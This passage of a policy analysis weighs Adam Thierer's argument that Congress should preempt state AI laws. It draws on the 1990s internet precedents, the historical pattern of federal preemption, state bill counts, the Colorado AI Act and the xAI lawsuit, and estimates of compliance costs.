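Thierer makes his fullest case that 1990s policy caused the digital economy's growth in the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*. He supports it with Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022, when the American digital economy had a gross output of more than $4 trillion, added $2.6 trillion in value (10 percent of gross domestic product), paid $1.3 trillion in compensation and provided 8.9 million jobs. These figures show that the sector is very large, but they cannot show how large it would have become under stricter rules. They also include telecommunications, which governments regulated throughout.

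The comparison with Europe is better evidence because it sets two policies side by side. Thierer counts 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies as American, finds it difficult to name a major European one, and blames European regulation. But the two economies also differed in other ways. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that more basic features of the American legal and technological system explain the country's lead. Janeway stresses in *The digital revolution* that the state, under the pressure of the Second World War and the Cold War, sponsored every component of modern computing and communications. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025) counts a state law among the inputs to American AI. California bans noncompete agreements, which lets employees leave to found rival companies.

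Goodman thinks federal restraint probably did not serve competition, innovation or social welfare, particularly after mobile devices spread. She states this in one sentence and does not argue for it. Her doubt is also mostly about a later period than the one Thierer praises, so even if she is right, Congress may have been right to wait in 1997.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has tried to measure the effect of one precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act (ITFA). Its *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) starts from a 2014 estimate by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, that state taxes raising the price of broadband by 2.5 percent would have reduced the number of connections by about 5 million, or 1.2 percent of fixed connections and 1.7 percent of mobile ones. Applying other research on connectivity and growth, CCIA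 calculated that the ITFA had added about $48 billion to GDP in 2014.

The estimate is a serious attempt to work out what would have happened without the law, but it supports a much smaller claim than Thierer's. The gain is about 0.3 percent of that year's GDP. CCIA itself reports that high-speed access spread from almost no households in 1998 to more than 90 percent. Losing one or two percent of connections would hardly have changed that. The estimate also concerns a tax on consumers, so it offers little guidance on how a safety or disclosure rule affects an AI developer.

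### Objections that better drafting would meet

Thierer has good reasons for likening AI to the early internet. Companies sell both across state lines, both become more valuable as more people use them, and both change faster than legislatures can act. Magaziner warned in 1999 that any policy tied to a particular technology would be "outmoded before it is enacted", and AI has developed faster than the internet did.

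Goodman takes the ITFA as the relevant precedent and finds three differences between it and the House moratorium:

- **Interstate character.** There was a strong case that online sales were inherently interstate, which is not true of every AI product.
- **Subject.** The ITFA covered taxes, which are easy to identify. The House text covered almost all regulation of a loosely defined technology.
- **Length.** The ITFA lasted three years at first, and the House moratorium would have lasted ten.

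The Center for American Progress (2025) makes the same objection about scope, adding that the ITFA gave explicit guidelines.

These objections defeat the House text but not the analogy, because Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which lasts three years and covers only model development, is much closer to the ITFA on all three counts. The draft still met strong resistance. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026) reports that legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the three-year ban. Goodman notes that some scholars think *Murphy v. NCAA* would invalidate even a tax ban like the ITFA.

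However a suspension of state AI rules is drafted, a state that gives up a safety rule exposes its residents to a risk, unless some other law covers it, whereas a state that gives up a tax loses revenue. The Internet Tax Freedom Act could have done only limited damage if Congress had misjudged it, so its success is weak evidence that suspending AI rules would be equally harmless.

### Section 230 as a warning

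Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws the opposite lesson from the 1990s in *A New Section 230* (2025). He argues that Section 230 let social media companies profit from addictive and harmful products, and that preemption would repeat the mistake with AI. He sees parallels in child safety, election disinformation, and the difficulty victims have in winning compensation. Senator Cantwell made the same comparison in 2025, calling the Blackburn-Cruz compromise "Section 230 on steroids" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*).

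This description of the law is loose. Section 230 blocks lawsuits even when they rest on general law, such as negligence or defamation. The House moratorium left general law in place, so an injured user could still have sued an AI company. Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, drew a similar distinction in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*. She said Section 230 barred private parties from suing, while the White House framework of 2026 focuses on preventing government interference. However, the framework's protection for developers whose models are misused by third parties comes close to Section 230.

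Carson is more persuasive about politics. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he told the Senate that Congress had passed Section 230 to settle whether platforms could moderate posts without taking on a publisher's liability. Courts then read it broadly, and Congress did little to update it, substantially narrowing the immunity only once, for sex trafficking in 2018. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230's Mistakes*, he says that "broad immunities for emerging industries rarely age well". An industry that grows up under a legal protection gains the money and the motive to defend it.

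This objection challenges the analogy itself. Carson and Thierer agree that 1990s policy had large effects, and in a letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies even grant that Section 230 played an important role in the early internet. The dispute is over whether the country should want the same results again. An expiry date would answer Carson only if Congress let the protection expire, and Congress did not let the ITFA expire.

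### How Congress treated other technologies

The internet is one of many new technologies for which Congress has decided whether to preempt state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed about a century of these decisions in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and found that Congress has typically preempted state law on a new technology only when it also set a federal rule.

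| Subject | What states could no longer do | Federal rule that replaced state law | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air safety (1958) | Regulate the use of airspace | Uniform rules from a new aviation agency | Many local matters, such as airport zoning |
| Airline fares (1978) | Regulate prices, routes and services | None; Congress cut federal controls too | Most other aviation law |
| Car emissions (1967) | Set their own limits | National limits | California could seek a waiver |
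| Nutrition labels (1990) | Require different labels | Strict national labels | Power to enforce the national rules |
| Labels on genetically modified food (2016) | Require their own labels | A much weaker national standard | Power to adopt an identical standard |
| Nuclear power | Regulate radiation safety | Federal licences and resident inspectors | Other rules, such as economic regulation |

Timing also mattered. Congress usually acted after state laws had begun to conflict but before they were entrenched. For example, carmakers asked for national standards only once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own limits in addition to California's.

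The dispute over labeling genetically modified food could lend Thierer's case some support. Less than a month after Vermont's labeling law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that overrode it and put a weak federal rule in its place. But about half the states had similar proposals pending, and most experts thought these foods posed no additional risk, while there is no such consensus about AI.

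Fu and Phillips-Robins admit that Congress has not always struck the right balance, and they note that critics blame the federal regulators of drugs and nuclear power for slowing innovation. Thierer's supporters can fairly point out that a federal rule might burden developers more than the state laws it replaced. Still, the historical pattern counts against any pause that puts nothing in place of state law, including the House moratorium and Thierer's 2024 proposal, though much less against his 2025 scheme, which includes federal oversight of frontier models.

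Airline deregulation is the exception in the table. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that Congress may sometimes preempt state law without regulating in its place. But he notes that by 1978 governments had decades of experience with air travel, and that Congress removed only a narrow set of rules. States kept their laws on damaged luggage, pilot licensing and driving an aeroplane on a public highway. Bullock argues that if Congress had banned state regulation of electricity when that technology was as new as AI is now, federal officials would have had to license electricians and respond to local blackouts.

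Bullock concedes that premature state rules can be hard to undo, and suggests that a two-year ban on narrow categories of state law might be short enough. A narrower text would address his complaint about scope, but his complaint about timing applies to any learning period, because it suspends state law before Congress has reached a conclusion. Congress deregulated airlines after concluding that competition would serve passengers better than government control.

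Levin raised a similar objection in his conversation with Thierer. He said that when Congress preempted the states in 1996, it wrote a law that set out how the market would work. Now it seemed to want to set no rules itself and stop the states from setting any. Thierer answered that Congress can choose to keep a field free of regulation and build a "policy firewall" between old rules and new technology. Levin agreed that Congress has that power, but they disagree about whether using it would be wise.

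Thierer then outlined a telecommunications act for AI that resembled his 2025 scheme but added protection for free speech. This plan is closer to the 1996 Act, which combined federal rules with exceptions for the states, than to a moratorium.

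## Whether state AI laws form a costly patchwork

Thierer's case for urgency depends on what the states are doing. State legislators had proposed more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025 when R Street published his main statement of that case late in the year (R Street, 2025). Early in 2026, he and Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, a free-market group, put the new total above 1,500 in R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*.

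Thierer objects to the content of these laws as well as their number. States differ on what makes a system "high-risk", which decisions are "consequential", and who counts as a developer, deployer or distributor. A company must study each definition to learn whether a law covers it, and small companies have fewer lawyers to do this. He also objects to the influence of large states. Few companies can afford to leave California, so they may follow its rules everywhere, an outcome he calls the "Sacramento effect". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, gave him another example in December 2025 when she said that her state's frontier-model law set the "national standard".

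A patchwork exists when states have different requirements and a company cannot meet them all with one product. If every company follows California's rules nationwide, the problem is different, because the rules may be bad but there is only one set of them.

The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*, a companion study to Thierer and Kolas's article, ranks the worst state AI policy ideas of 2025 by category. The Colorado AI Act comes first. The list also includes New York's proposed robot tax, Nevada's ban on AI mental health care and New York's frontier-model law. Governors had signed the measures in six of the ten categories, and those in the other four were only proposals. Thierer and Kolas fear that such ideas spread from state to state, which they call "policy contagion".

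### The commerce power and the Articles of Confederation

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and few people doubt that this covers AI sold nationwide. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court (2023) treated the same point about pork as undisputed. It is less clear what limits the states when Congress has not acted. Courts infer some limits from the same clause under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine. American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* divides the doctrine into three rules: a state may not discriminate against outside businesses, control commerce beyond its borders, or burden interstate commerce excessively.

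The Court rejected the pork producers' challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in conditions below its standards, wherever farmers raised them. In an article on R Street's website, Thierer and Frazier argue that AI is different. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest for other states, but they say no laboratory can afford to train a model to two standards, let alone fifty. They add that a small change in training can alter a model's answers everywhere. They prefer a 1981 precedent, *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways*, in which the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks because it burdened traffic between states.

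This is a good argument against a state law that dictates how a laboratory trains its models, but it does not apply to laws that require a company to publish a safety plan or tell users they are talking to a machine. Neither requirement calls for a second model, and a company can show different notices in different states.

Judges are unlikely to strike down many state AI laws on these grounds. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Limits Challenges to State Laws and Regulatory Authority*, even a law with large effects in other states will probably survive unless its purpose is protectionist. The International Center for Law & Economics, which shares Thierer's worry about patchworks, concedes that the courts have retreated from policing them. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) calls Trump's order to sue the states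 "at odds with doctrinal evolution". This weakens the administration's litigation plan but helps Thierer's case for a statute, because if judges will not remove burdensome state laws, only Congress can.

Thierer and Frazier warn of an "Algorithmic Articles of Confederation". Under the original Articles, the first American constitution, Congress had almost no power over trade, and states raised barriers against one another's goods until the present Constitution took effect. The comparison is loose, because the states of the 1780s favoured their own merchants, whereas state AI laws generally bind local and outside companies alike. Congress also now has the power to intervene, though its members have not agreed on how.

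### The argument about China

Thierer describes an "AI Cold War" in which China promotes its AI systems abroad through its Digital Silk Road programme. He argues that if China wins the race to spread AI, its values of control and censorship will spread too. State laws that slow American companies would therefore help China.

Thierer does not measure the slowdown. The same article estimates that companies would spend $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, a year in which states passed well over a hundred AI laws. Many of those laws had not taken effect, and spending might have been higher without them, so the figures do not refute him. But to support his claim, he would have to show that companies delayed products or moved investment because of state AI laws. He offers no such evidence when he makes the argument about China.

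Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier replied on Schneier on Security that the complaint about compliance "rings hollow" because AI companies already comply with European rules much more onerous than any state's. Their point applies best to the largest companies, which can afford to comply and which also build the frontier models that a race with China would mostly depend on.

### What the counts of bills can prove

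Several groups have checked the numbers, using different sources. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, used a Vanderbilt University database compiled from state legislative records. It also cited a much narrower tracker from IAPP, which lists only cross-sector bills that apply to private organisations. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, took figures from the tracking service MultiState. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) used the count of Brennen's own centre at New York University (NYU), and *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (Goodwin, 2026) cited a Stanford report.

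| Source of the 2025 count | Bills | Laws | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 | All AI bills, to 11 August |
| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 | General rules for private organisations, to July |
| MultiState, in Hayden | 1,136 | 136 | AI-related bills |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, in Thierer and Frazier's article for R Street | over 1,200 | over 180 | AI-related bills |
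| NYU, in Brennen | not given | 159 | Full year; 37 data centre laws counted separately |
| Stanford, in Goodwin | not given | 150 | AI-related laws |

Dates explain only part of the variation. Vanderbilt had found more laws by August than NYU found in the whole year, so the two must define an AI law differently. Bill totals for 2026 vary too. The Free State Foundation (2026) found just over 800 bills in the National Conference of State Legislatures' tracker in March, while Goodwin reported more than 1,500 in June.

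Hayden sorted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject. Forty-three were budget measures, such as money for university programmes, and 82 dealt with deepfakes. Only 33 laws, or 12 percent, contained rules specifically for companies or others that develop or use AI, and they came from 12 states. Laws aimed at developers alone would be a smaller share.

The number of AI bills shows how interested legislators are in AI, but it is poor evidence of what companies must do, since most bills fail. The number of laws is better evidence, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about large states, because one strict California law could affect the industry more than fifty laws on deepfakes would.

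Winters and Weiland also found that 62 percent of the laws in the Vanderbilt database came from states that Trump won in 2024, which shows that Democratic states are not the only ones regulating AI. But Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62 percent, so those states passed laws at the average rate. California ranked twelfth by number of laws, although its market gives its laws far more reach than North Dakota's.

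### Whether the laws converge or conflict

In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at what the laws required and concluded that the feared chaos had not appeared. Most states had regulated particular uses of AI. Of the states that passed AI laws in 2024, 22 had banned AI-generated child abuse images or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 had regulated AI in political advertising. Only Colorado had placed broad duties on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, where companies spend heavily on one product for the whole country. They warned that bills then pending in several states could still produce conflicts.

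The frontier-model laws passed since then in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to do the same things, publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York allows 72 hours for a report, according to Hayden, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois also requires yearly audits by outside organisations, which Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) says will begin in 2028. A developer can comply in all three states by meeting the shortest reporting deadline and paying for the audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds "signs of an emerging consensus" in these laws and in similar bills elsewhere.

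OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. According to Engine, the company spoke of "reverse federalism", in which a few big states' rules become the national standard. That is close to what Thierer calls the Sacramento effect. The frontier laws support his complaint about large states but weaken his complaint about conflicting rules. He and Frazier accept that the New York and California laws are milder than earlier drafts, and they want CAISI to set similar guidelines. On frontier models, the two sides now disagree more about who should write the rules than about their content.

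Chatbot laws vary more from state to state. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, from eight Republican-controlled and six Democratic-controlled states. Most build on the 2025 laws of California and New York, which require warnings that a chatbot is not human and protections against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican-backed bills are more likely to add strong age checks and parental supervision. A company could apply the strictest age check everywhere, but then adults in other states would have to prove their age too.

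Thierer and Kolas add that legislators wrote these laws with text chatbots in mind. They fear that repeated notices could interrupt AI tools that help people with hearing or memory problems. They also object to bans on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois. State laws on AI therapy do differ. As Hayden describes them, Illinois forbids AI to communicate with clients as a therapist, while Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose what they are and protect users' data. A company can therefore sell such a chatbot in Utah but not in Illinois. Thierer sees this as fragmentation, but it also lets the two states test opposite policies on an unsettled question.

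### Colorado as the test case

The Colorado AI Act covered AI used in important decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care, housing and insurance. Besides the duty of care and impact assessments, it required companies to run risk-management programmes, tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, and report discrimination risks to the state's attorney general. A violation could cost $20,000, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against the state.

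Governor Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI law from the start. A month after signing it in May 2024, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor said they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and other Colorado politicians asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. That August Weiser called the law "really problematic", and the legislature moved its start date from February to June 2026 in a special session, without changing its content.

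xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law would force it to build Colorado's views on diversity into its chatbot, Grok, in violation of the First Amendment. It also made the dormant Commerce Clause argument, saying that the law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident and that xAI had no office in the state. But xAI's own complaint mentions its many Grok users in Colorado, which makes it harder to portray the law as a rule for other states. The Justice Department joined the case but relied on equal protection in its announcement. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

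On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that xAI and Weiser had agreed to. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) says that the court blocked it. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also anticipated a replacement law.

Polis signed that replacement on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. They must also let people correct wrong data and offer them a human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the changes may make some or all of xAI's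 claims moot, though McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well.

Before the repeal, Thierer and Kolas had already cited Colorado's delays as a case of "buyer's remorse". Defenders of state lawmaking can answer that Colorado corrected its mistake before any company had to comply, and that other states learned from it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas passed a much narrower law, and Brennen reports the "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad laws on algorithmic discrimination, the policy that topped the "Terrible Ten". But Colorado took two years to fix its law, and the final push came amid a lawsuit and federal threats, so the state may not have changed course entirely on its own. Opponents also still use the old law in their arguments. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that a new federal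 proposal cited it in July.

The replacement gives Thierer better evidence of conflicting definitions. California's own rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared the two in *A view from DC*. California exempts most companies with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue, unless they handle a lot of personal data or make most of their money by selling it. It also covers only systems that make a decision without meaningful human involvement. Colorado has no exemption for small companies, and it covers systems that only influence a decision, if the influence is more than trivial and affects the outcome.

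Suppose a lender has $10 million in revenue and handles little personal data, and its staff use an AI-generated credit score as one factor among several. California's rules would not apply to it, for two separate reasons. Colorado would probably require it to give notices, explain refusals and offer human review. The lender can comply with both states' rules by following Colorado's, but it needs legal advice to know that.

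### What compliance would cost

Thierer cites an estimate by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. He doesn't explain the institute's method. Colorado has repealed the law, so nobody can test the forecast.

California's estimates are better documented. The state commissioned an economic assessment of its privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. Economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University prepared it using conventional economic models, according to the version of Rinehart's article on the forum LessWrong. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) concluded that complying with such rules could cost billions of dollars across the economy. AEI reports that a separate fiscal analysis of AB 1018, a California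 bill on automated decisions, found that the bill could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure measures government spending, not the burden on start-ups.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its new rules would cost. As examples of what might be expensive, he cited requirements in the October draft that companies name each source of the personal data they use, including data brokers, and in some cases list within 15 days every third party that holds relevant data about a consumer. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

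These figures estimate what one state's rules would cost rather than the cost of a patchwork. A federal law with the same duties would cost companies about as much in that state. The cost of a patchwork is the extra amount companies pay because state rules differ, such as the lender's legal advice or a second version of a product. Thierer would need an estimate of that amount to show that uniformity itself saves much money. Without one, the figures support weaker regulation, which Congress could provide only by choosing weaker federal rules or none.

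### Who gains from preemption

Thierer says small companies would gain most from federal preemption. He quotes a technology scholar's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", since large companies can get through it and small ones cannot. The Center for American Progress grants that small companies' worries about cost "may not be baseless", but thinks large ones would gain "just as much, if not more". It argues that large companies can manage a patchwork but want to escape scrutiny by the states. It also blames them for the patchwork, because technology companies opposed federal privacy bills that would have set a common standard.

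Both can be right. A legal bill of $100,000 could bankrupt a start-up but would hardly matter to Google, so the start-up gains more from avoiding it, relative to its size. Google may still save more money in total because it sells more products in more states.

The answer also depends on which laws Congress preempts. Frontier-model laws bind only a few of the largest developers, so those developers would be the first to gain from preemption of these laws. Engine, which represents start-ups, argues that the laws also affect smaller companies that build on those models, but these effects are indirect. Laws on automated decisions and chatbots can bind small companies directly, as Colorado's will. Obernolte and Trahan's draft covered only model development, so it would have replaced state rules with federal duties for the largest developers and left the small Colorado lender with the same paperwork.
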